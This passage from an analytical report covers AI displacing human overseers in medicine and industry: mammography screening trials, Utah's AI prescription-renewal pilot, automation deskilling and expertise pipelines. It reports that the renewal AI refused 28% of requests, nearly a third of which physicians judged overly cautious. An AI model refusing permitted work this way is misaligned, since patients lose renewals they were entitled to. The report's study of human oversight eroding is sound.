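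Radiologists also leave an unusually direct record of their judgment. A hospital's archive stores each image with the radiologist's report, so it holds nearly everything the expert looked at and the conclusion. An archive of mammograms is therefore a fuller record than a refinery's log, which leaves out cues such as the smell of burning.

Later events often show whether the radiologist was right. A biopsy confirms a cancer, or a woman whose mammogram looked normal develops a tumour before her next screening (an interval cancer). Developers can therefore train a model on these outcomes, so it need not repeat the radiologists' mistakes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that one program, Transpara, correctly classifies about half of interval cancers. A program that only imitated the original readers would have tended to call those mammograms normal, as they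 did.

### The second reader in Swedish breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first randomised trial to put such software into a screening programme. The trial assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also helped the radiologists look for suspicious areas.

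The trial removed the second radiologist only for women at low or intermediate risk, who made up about 90% of the AI group, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. At least one radiologist still looked at every woman's mammogram.

The old arrangement takes 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, and the new one takes about 1,100, which is 45% fewer. The interim results, from the first 80,033 women, showed a 44% cut in reading workload, so dropping second readings accounts for the whole saving.

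| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rise in the share of cancers detected was statistically significant, but the 12% drop in interval cancers was not, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did.

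With about 53,000 women in each group, AI-supported reading found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared later as interval cancers. Some of the other 60 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. It is somewhat reassuring that the improvement held for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

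The trial shows that software can replace the second reader for most women, but not what the remaining radiologist adds, because no group had its mammograms read by the software alone. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing that. Two radiologists and an AI read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not know the AI's result. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. The AI alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, with a margin of error from 7% fewer to 4% more.

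On that evidence, even the first reader may add little to the number of cancers found. But under "AI alone", a panel of radiologists considered the mammograms that the AI flagged, so software did not decide which women to call back.

### Programmes that changed their staffing

Denmark's screening programme cut its radiologists' reading workload by 33.5% with AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures compare two periods, not randomised groups, so other changes may have helped. Screening programmes are short of radiologists and can give them other work, so cutting reading by a third need not cut the number of radiologists by a third.

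Germany's screening programme requires two independent radiologists. In a study of 463,094 women there, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while the proportion of women called back hardly differed. Similar software replaced one of the two readers in another country but assisted both in Germany, and the rules explain this difference better than the technology does.

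iKang, a Chinese company that sells health check-ups, mostly to employers, made a much deeper cut. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) report in *AI Didn't Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One* that iKang went from about 400 radiologists to 160 while still reading 8 million images a year. It used to have two or three radiologists at each of more than 150 branches, where they divided the images between them. Now an AI reads every scan first and marks suspicious areas. A radiologist, usually in one of 16 regional centres, then reads the whole scan and makes the final judgment.

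iKang estimates that this halved reading time, which on its own would have reduced the need for radiologists from 400 to 200. Pooling the work probably explains much of the rest, since a quiet branch no longer leaves its own radiologist idle. The company also pays bonuses for extra reading. Each radiologist now handles about 50,000 images a year instead of 20,000, or roughly 200 per working day.

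iKang reports that missed diagnoses and misreadings fell, and that complaints, which were few to begin with, dropped by about half. The case study relies on the company's own figures and gives no error rates. It would be useful to know whether radiologists still read the whole scan as carefully at 200 images a day as they did at 80.

iKang is the closest match so far to the argument that overseers become too expensive to keep once AI has learned their judgment. It bought its AI from an outside supplier, which had built it from millions of past images and results, and more than half the posts disappeared. But if those images and results came from outside iKang, its own radiologists could not have saved their jobs by withholding what they knew.

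### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Liu and Kovács (2026), in *Big Tech's Looming Capability Crisis*, recall that he also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

Since then, the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has increased its radiology staff by 55% in a decade, according to a New York Times investigation cited by Gong and colleagues. Knowable Magazine reports that the number of radiologists should grow by at least 26% over the next three decades, or about 0.8% a year. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a nationwide shortage of radiologists, with salaries still very high and many jobs advertised.

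The forecast may have contributed to that shortage. In 2020, graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of US radiology training places, which the Gazette attributes to students thinking the career was too risky. By 2024, the number choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled. But doctors who trained abroad can fill places that American graduates avoid, so the forecast may have affected who became a radiologist more than it affected the total number of radiologists.

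Hinton was more accurate about what AI would be able to do. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from Europe's breast imaging society, cites a program that read mammograms better than 61% of 101 radiologists, even without the women's earlier images. But he also assumed that employers would stop needing radiologists once software could read images as well as they do. That assumption, premise 5 of the argument against overseers, has so far been wrong in American radiology.

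### Why most radiologists are still employed

Reading images takes up only 36.4% of radiologists' time, according to figures a reader quotes from an essay in Works in Progress. If AI halved that time, it would free about 18% of each radiologist's week, and a 22% rise in total work would use up the saving. Guidelines now recommend mammograms for women in their forties and early seventies, which will increase the number of readings programmes need.

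These two facts explain most of the contrast between the Mayo Clinic and iKang. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that one Mayo radiologist, Potretzke, helped develop a tool that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. The clinic has kept hiring. At iKang, radiologists sat at separate workstations reading one scan after another, and a general physician wrote the final report. Reading scans was almost all of the radiologists' job, so when AI halved their reading time, it removed nearly half their work, and the number of images did not grow to make up for it.

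Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, an opinion piece, argues that radiologists' salaries make up less than 1% of a hospital's operating costs, so cutting their jobs saves little compared with the risk of having no one clearly responsible. Regulators can also specify who may use a product. The US authorisation for one stroke-detection app, quoted in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, specifies vascular neurologists and users with similar training.

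Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a radiologist's legal risk depends on whether an AI flagged the problem and when the radiologist read the scan. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes one in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient, but when an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did. In another experiment, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. A hospital acting on this result would have its radiologists read every scan twice, so the AI would save no time.

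Liability is a much stronger reason to keep the first radiologist than the second, because one is enough to take legal responsibility for reading a mammogram. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

Human checks also remain partly because the models are narrow. AuntMinnie points out that most radiology tools look for one finding in one kind of image, while a complicated scan may require checks on dozens of organ systems. Mammography suits software because the question is always the same. This may not last, because models have kept improving, and a radiologist whose job depends on their narrowness is less secure than one who also does other work.

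### Results that no clinician checks

In a few uses, software gives a result that no clinician has reviewed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such software, IDx-DR, in 2018. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. It is for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

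In the trial behind the authorisation, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 900 patients at ten primary-care sites. It detected more than mild disease in 87.2% of the patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, so he had an interest in the result. The FDA has since authorised competing products.

Autonomous reading of chest X-rays has a narrower scope. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues a report by itself only if it is highly confident that the X-ray shows no abnormality. Every other X-ray goes to a radiologist. When Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested a tool of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, it flagged 99.1% of the abnormal ones. It could have reported 120 X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, without a radiologist. Normal X-rays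 are also the quickest to read, so the share of radiologists' reading time saved would probably be smaller than 7.8%.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to pay $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines through an AI service called Doctronic (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). A chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send the renewal to a pharmacy or pass the patient to a doctor. The state waived certain laws to allow this. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor, according to Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

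The contract removes the human check in stages. According to Healthesystems, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. A monthly review then continues until the contract ends. But Nonalgorithmic reports that the 250 applies to each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check on 10% of cases.

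Seven months after its launch, Utah's AI prescription programme was still in its first stage, with physicians reviewing every renewal. When the medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme in April, officials said that physician review made it safe to continue (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026). By the end of September, patients had made 2,317 requests, and the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them.

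Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors, but that figure is generous because it counts every renewal accepted by either of two physicians. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed 91% of the time. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. Both agreement rates are below those required by Utah's contract with another company, Legion, which call for more than 98% in the first 250 requests and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

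The right standard is hard to set because doctors also disagree with one another. According to slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree among themselves. An average agreement rate can still hide dangerous cases. The state's volunteer reviewers flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both physicians disagreed with the AI. If one renewal in 500 were dangerous, reviewers would have a 61% chance of finding none in the first 250, but only an 8% chance of finding none in all 1,250.

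A larger batch would not help if the physicians lack the same information as the software. They used what the AI had gathered to judge whether renewals were appropriate. Some medicines on the list, such as the thyroid drug levothyroxine, require blood tests to be used safely. Nonalgorithmic cites researchers who found no public evidence that the system can obtain laboratory results. Alan Smith, who chairs the licensing board, gives the example of a patient on blood thinners who has since developed a stomach ulcer. The ulcer is a broken-leg cue, and a doctor who reads only the chatbot's summary could miss it too.

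The reviewing physicians are also helping to reduce the need for review. The AI declined 28% of renewal requests, and the physicians called 31% of those refusals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, which would let it handle up to about another 9% of all requests without passing them to a doctor. Oskowitz also expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients, which would spread doctors' oversight more thinly even if every patient still had a doctor.

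It is still unclear whether patients benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits. The state has still expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four pilots by October, with two large health systems taking part. One pilot lets an AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case (WBAP, *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?*, 2026).

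In November Utah published a draft law that defines "meaningful review". A licensed clinician would have to evaluate each result for the individual patient before it took effect, and have the power to change it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or approving more results than anyone could properly judge would not count. Doctronic's later stages would therefore lack meaningful review. The draft permits this only under a temporary agreement with the state, and whoever controls such a system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider. If the draft became law, a company could be held responsible for a decision that no clinician had seen, so the need for someone to blame would be a weaker reason to keep clinicians.

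### Which checks went first

The first checks removed were those least likely to change the result. In the Swedish trial, only about eight in every 1,000 women had a cancer found at screening or before the next round. Among women the software rated as low or intermediate risk, a second radiologist had few cancers left to find. Oxipit's product likewise handles only the X-rays it classifies as clearly normal, and a prescription renewal repeats a decision a doctor has already made.

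In each case the question is narrow, the same kind of information is available every time, and people still review the cases that look worrying. This saves a lot of labour where most patients are healthy, but fewer people, or nobody, will look again at the patients whose problems the software misses. In screening, the next appointment may catch a missed cancer, although it can grow in the meantime. A patient whose prescription renews automatically may go much longer than before without seeing a doctor.

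Some patients would get no result if a clinician had to check it. IDx-DR brought eye tests to clinics that had no eye specialist, and Doctronic's founders say that patients often stop taking their medicine because they have difficulty getting a prescription. Software can help those patients even if it isn't as good as a clinician. That reasoning doesn't apply to iKang, whose patients already had radiologists. Most of the radiologists who kept their jobs there were experienced, and they had learned to read scans by doing the routine work that the AI now does first.

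## Whether overseers keep their skill and who replaces them

If iKang's remaining radiologists lose their skills, or nobody younger acquires them, the company will find it hard to go back to reading scans without software, which is premise 6 of the argument against overseers. Losing skill also matters where employers keep all their overseers, because an overseer who can no longer judge the system's output adds nothing.

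### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make its operators' job harder. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, so operators get the most unusual and difficult situations. Automation also takes away the everyday control work that used to prepare operators for those situations.

Operators lose their skill with the controls first. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and it settles quickly, while inexperienced operators overshoot, overcorrect and make the process oscillate. Bainbridge expected operators who had only watched for years to behave like beginners again, when something was already wrong. They would struggle to tell whether the fault or their own corrections were causing the readings to swing.

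Operators also need to know how the plant behaves and what it is currently doing. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge thought operators would retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from an automatic controller has no time to do this.

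Watching doesn't make up for the lost practice. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Operators learn on the job when a system needs their help every day, but when it needs help only once in three years, somebody has to pay to train them. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automation may need the most spending on operators' skills. An important exception is a process that can shut itself down simply and cheaply, because little then depends on what the operator remembers.

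Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Running it by hand presumably made them the best practised operators in the company. Elsewhere, former manual operators monitored the new systems, and Bainbridge worried that the systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

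### Missing what is rare

Overseers can also miss a larger share of errors without losing any skill. People tend to miss a higher proportion of the targets they search for when those targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A better system makes fewer errors, so its overseer may catch a smaller proportion of them.

A simple model shows how this could happen to a careful inspector. Each part gives the inspector an impression of how suspicious it looks. Sound parts average 0 and faulty parts average 2, and both kinds scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The inspector rejects any part above a certain bar. To make the fewest mistakes in total, the bar should be at

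bar = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) / p)

where p is the share of parts that are faulty and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of parts that are faulty | Best bar | Faulty parts missed | Sound parts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 54% | 2% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The inspector can tell sound parts from faulty ones equally well in every row. The misses increase because a slightly suspicious part is probably sound when nearly all parts are sound. Real inspectors may not follow this rule exactly. The rule also counts a missed fault as no worse than a wrongly rejected part. If a miss were 99 times as bad, the best bar for the bottom row would return to 1.0 and the inspector would miss only 16% of the faults.

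More practice at telling good parts from bad would therefore do little to prevent this kind of miss. Employers could instead make clear how serious a miss is, or use software to send people a batch of doubtful cases in which faults are common. With the second approach, nobody checks the cases that the software wrongly classifies as safe.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing their skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

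Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors got used to it.

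Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

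The study has weaknesses that its authors and others have pointed out. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382 (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). A heavier workload might have made doctors less thorough.

Budzyń and colleagues explain most of that increase. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from the waiting list for diagnosis. Doctors may therefore have replaced screening colonoscopies with diagnostic ones, and their total workload may have risen much less than the figures suggest. But patients from the waiting list may also have been more or less likely to have an adenoma than earlier patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They did not know why 37% of the patients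 had come, so they could not adjust well for that.

Results with the AI on add to this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% found before it was introduced. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, as it did. Budzyń and colleagues think it more likely that the doctors' own performance got worse and the AI made up only part of the loss, but their study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

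Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Shorter inspections would suggest that doctors were taking less care, while finding less in the same time would suggest that they were seeing less well. Zhou also notes that detection rates were below the American target of 35%, so the result may not apply in the United States.

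The headline figure may also exaggerate the danger to patients. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Doctors found six cancers before and eight after, too few to show a trend. Replying to letters about the study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), members of the Polish team described their work as generating a hypothesis that clinical trials should test.

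### Japan and Norway

Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, it compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

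This study is larger and longer than the Polish one, but doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide some harm from the AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, although the Polish study included only experienced ones.

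A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, notes that in the Japanese data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and cancers when they worked without AI, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Since the study matched patients instead of randomising them, the groups may also have differed. Either way, the result gives no sign that using AI on other days had made doctors worse at finding cancers without it.

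In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied thirteen doctors in Norway who together performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

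| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so the study does not rule out a moderate loss. Of the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

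Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline was temporary. Those doctors switched between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. This is plausible, but the Japanese centre also ran rooms with and without AI side by side for three years, and detection without AI did not decline.

If AI did cause the decline in Poland, the doctors may have looked less carefully for adenomas rather than lost their skill at finding them. To rule out other causes, Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with so much experience were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months. The same argument makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused.

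It is easier to start looking carefully again than to regain a lost ability, but that may not help in a control room. A doctor can take a few weeks to readjust, whereas an operator has to perform well as soon as the controller fails.

Colonoscopy is also a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because doctors with AI still steer the camera and look at every image, and in Poland and Japan they regularly worked without AI. The operators at Yokkaichi no longer adjust their distillation column's valves by hand. In their reply to the letters, the Polish team cites research that found pilots had weaker manual flying skills after heavy use of automation, a situation closer to the operators'. ENEOS could test its operators by having them run the column on the simulator once a year and comparing the results with the plant's old records.

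### Skills that nobody needs any more

Losing a skill does no harm if it is no longer needed. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without open surgery.

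Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that if software reliably points out polyps during colonoscopy, doctors can spend less effort on spotting them and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the software is unavailable or wrong.

The surgical example applies only where a better tool has taken over the emergencies as well as the routine work. That had not happened with F. L. Smidth's cement kilns in 1990, because people still handled part of the start-up. An employer therefore needs to know, for each skill, what will happen when the automation fails. The old skill can go if another automatic system will make the process safe, but a person who is expected to take over needs practice.

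### Keeping overseers in practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They focus on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, but their remedies draw on research into other kinds of automation. Most of the remedies are meant to keep overseers attentive. Overseers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's, answer short questions at risky moments, review related actions in batches, take compulsory breaks or hand over to someone else. Employers could stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible, and could bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

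Fewer of the remedies preserve overseers' skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that employers rotate them between assisted and unassisted work. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice with the AI off and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. Bainbridge had suggested giving operators manual control for a short time in every shift, or a simulator if that was impossible.

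The loss from such practice depends on how much worse people perform than the machine. The program at Yokkaichi used 40% less steam than manual control, so running the column by hand for one shift in 20 would raise its average steam use by about 3%, if the operators did as well as before. That increase might be acceptable if it keeps operators able to run the column when the program fails. Where a mistake could injure someone, operators would have to practice on a simulator instead.

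Simulators have limits too. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach how a process generally behaves, but trainees need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so trainers can only teach general ways of working out what is wrong, using faults that they know about and the trainees don't. Bainbridge found it odd that companies trained operators to follow written procedures and then relied on them to work out what to do when the procedures didn't cover a situation.

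Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, both to test overseers and to decide when someone needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An employer could avoid most of this problem by planting errors in a queue of finished work and revealing them afterwards, but couldn't safely plant them in the controls of a working reactor.

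Some of these remedies would also make the overseers easier to automate. An employer that asks overseers to commit to a decision beforehand, and to state what evidence would change their minds, also collects the reasons that ordinary logs leave out. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse monitoring data to evaluate staff, but using those answers to train a replacement would threaten the overseers' jobs more.

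Mitchell and colleagues did not test their proposals together, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They consider the objection that AI has modest effects on thinking and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that approving an agent's actions as they happen is harder than judging a search result, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. They also cite users' own reports of fading attention and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. This is weak evidence about experienced professionals, and the Norwegian colonoscopy results fit the objection better than the reply. But even if the effect is small, occasional unassisted practice is justified if there is a small chance that an overseer will have to take over something important.

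### How routine work makes experts

Even perfect refresher training can't produce replacements for today's overseers when they retire, because it only maintains skills people already have. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from Europe's transplant society, uses the word "never-skilling" to describe clinicians who start relying on AI before they have learned the basics.

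The Norwegian study hints at this. Inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After the researchers removed it, the doctors did about as well as they had before using it, adjusting for differences between patients. The AI had helped them find polyps without measurably improving their own skill. However, some of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

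Catalini and colleagues turn the problem into an equation, which they call the Missing Junior Loop. It gives the rate at which the stock of human expertise changes:

change in S = δ × E^γ × (M + σ × Z)^(1 − γ) − d × S

- S is the stock of expertise, written S_nm in the paper.
- E is time spent on education.
- M is time spent doing routine, measurable work.
- Z is time spent practising in simulations.
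- σ (sigma) is how good an hour of simulation is compared with an hour of real work, from 0 to 1.
- γ (gamma) is how much the skill depends on education as opposed to practice, also between 0 and 1.
- δ (delta) converts learning into expertise.
- d is the share of expertise lost each year, for example through forgetting.

Routine work appears in the equation because it teaches juniors which details matter and shows them failures that theory does not predict. If software takes over that work, M falls, new expertise arrives more slowly and the existing stock keeps shrinking.

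Over a long period, the stock settles where gains equal losses. If education stays the same, the long-run stock is proportional to practice raised to the power 1 − γ. If γ = 0.3 and automation cuts practice to 20% of its old level, the long-run stock falls to 0.2^0.7, or about 32% of what it was. Adding simulation that brings effective practice up to 50% of its old level raises the stock to 0.5^0.7, or about 62%.

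That extra practice has to make up the difference between 20% and 50%. If an hour in the simulator is worth 0.6 of an hour of real work, trainees need half as many simulator hours as they used to spend practicing on the job. If it is worth only 0.3, they need as many hours in the simulator as they used to spend on the job.

Catalini and colleagues don't estimate γ, and it makes a large difference:

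| Practice compared with before | Long-run expertise if γ = 0.3 | Long-run expertise if γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 62% | 81% |
| 20% | 32% | 62% |
| 10% | 20% | 50% |

Education is a poor substitute for practice when γ is low. If γ is 0.3 and practice falls to 20% of its former level, trainees would need about 43 times as much education to compensate. With no practice at all, expertise falls to zero however long they study.

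A smaller stock of expertise also makes oversight more expensive. Catalini and colleagues' cost formula implies that a fall to 32% would roughly triple the cost of each check if pay stayed the same. Employers would then have a further reason to leave the system unchecked, and might hire even fewer trainees as a result.

The equation probably underestimates how much skill existing experts keep. It uses the same rule for learning a skill and for keeping it, although keeping a skill may take much less practice than learning it. Under this rule, the Yokkaichi operators who ran their column by hand for one shift in 20 would end up with 12% of their former expertise, which seems too low for people who had controlled it for years.

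It also counts every hour of routine work equally. A trainee may lose very little if software takes over the most repetitive tenth of their cases, but may have no way to progress from the easy cases to the hardest if it takes over the moderately difficult ones, which a beginner can just about manage. An employer that wants future overseers might therefore keep giving trainees some of the work that teaches them most, even if its software could do that work more cheaply.

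### Who pays for the practice

Trainees' routine work has usually covered part of the cost of their training. Catalini and colleagues describe a change from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice". This change could reduce the number of trainees, as some invented figures illustrate.

A company pays a trainee inspector $60,000 a year and spends another $20,000 a year on teaching by an experienced colleague. The trainee's routine work is worth $70,000 a year, so three years of training cost the company $30,000. Trained inspectors stay four years on average, and each year their work is worth $30,000 more than the company pays them. The company therefore gains $120,000, or $90,000 after subtracting the cost of training.

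Now software does most of the routine work, and what remains for the trainee is worth only $20,000 a year. Training costs $180,000 over the three years and still brings back $120,000, so the company stops hiring trainees. It might stop even if it expected to need inspectors later, because it could hope to hire someone another company had trained. If every company reasons this way, there will be no trained inspectors to hire.

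Several things could close the $60,000 gap. The trainee could accept $40,000 a year instead of $60,000, though not everyone can afford to. Better simulators could shorten the training, and companies could share them. If experienced inspectors became scarce, their higher value might make training worthwhile again. But their pay would probably rise too, so most of the gain would go to the inspectors rather than to the company that trained them. The prospect of higher pay could then persuade trainees to bear more of the cost themselves.

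AI might also speed up training. Catalini and colleagues expect it to create realistic exercises fitted to each learner, so that a trainee could see in a month the range of cases that once took years. That would help most in work like reading mammograms, where hospitals have archives of cases with known outcomes. It would help less with rare plant emergencies, because trainers have few real examples to base exercises on.

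### What hiring figures can show

Catalini and colleagues support their argument by citing Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that demand for entry-level workers was falling in occupations exposed to AI. In a newer paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

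Studies from other countries are less clear. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026). Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to other causes, such as a weak job market.

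None of these studies measures the supply of overseers. Many of the jobs that are highly exposed to AI don't involve supervising a plant, a production line or a patient's treatment. A young person who can't find work in one of these jobs may still train as a refinery operator.

Fewer trainees need not mean a shortage either, because employers that give each overseer more to oversee will need fewer of them. A company with 100 overseers, evenly spread over 25-year careers, loses four a year to retirement. If it decides that 60 are enough, it can stop recruiting for ten years without leaving a post empty or dismissing anyone. But if an overseer takes five years to train, the company has to start recruiting again in the fifth year, when it still has 80 overseers and appears to have 20 too many. If it waits until it is short of people, it will stay short for the five years it takes to train new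 ones.

Expertise also declines too slowly for early figures to show much. In the worked case above, with practice cut to 20% and a tenth of expertise lost each year, the stock of expertise would be at 94% of its old level after one year, 73% after five, and half after about 14. Employment figures since 2022 could therefore look much the same whether or not a shortage is coming.

Regulators and employers could get earlier warning by tracking the ages of qualified overseers, the number of trainees who finish, how long they take to qualify and how well they perform with the automation off. Rising pay for experienced people alongside falling recruitment of beginners would be a particularly bad sign, since it would mean that employers wanted the skill but were not training people in it.

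## Why employers keep or drop the human

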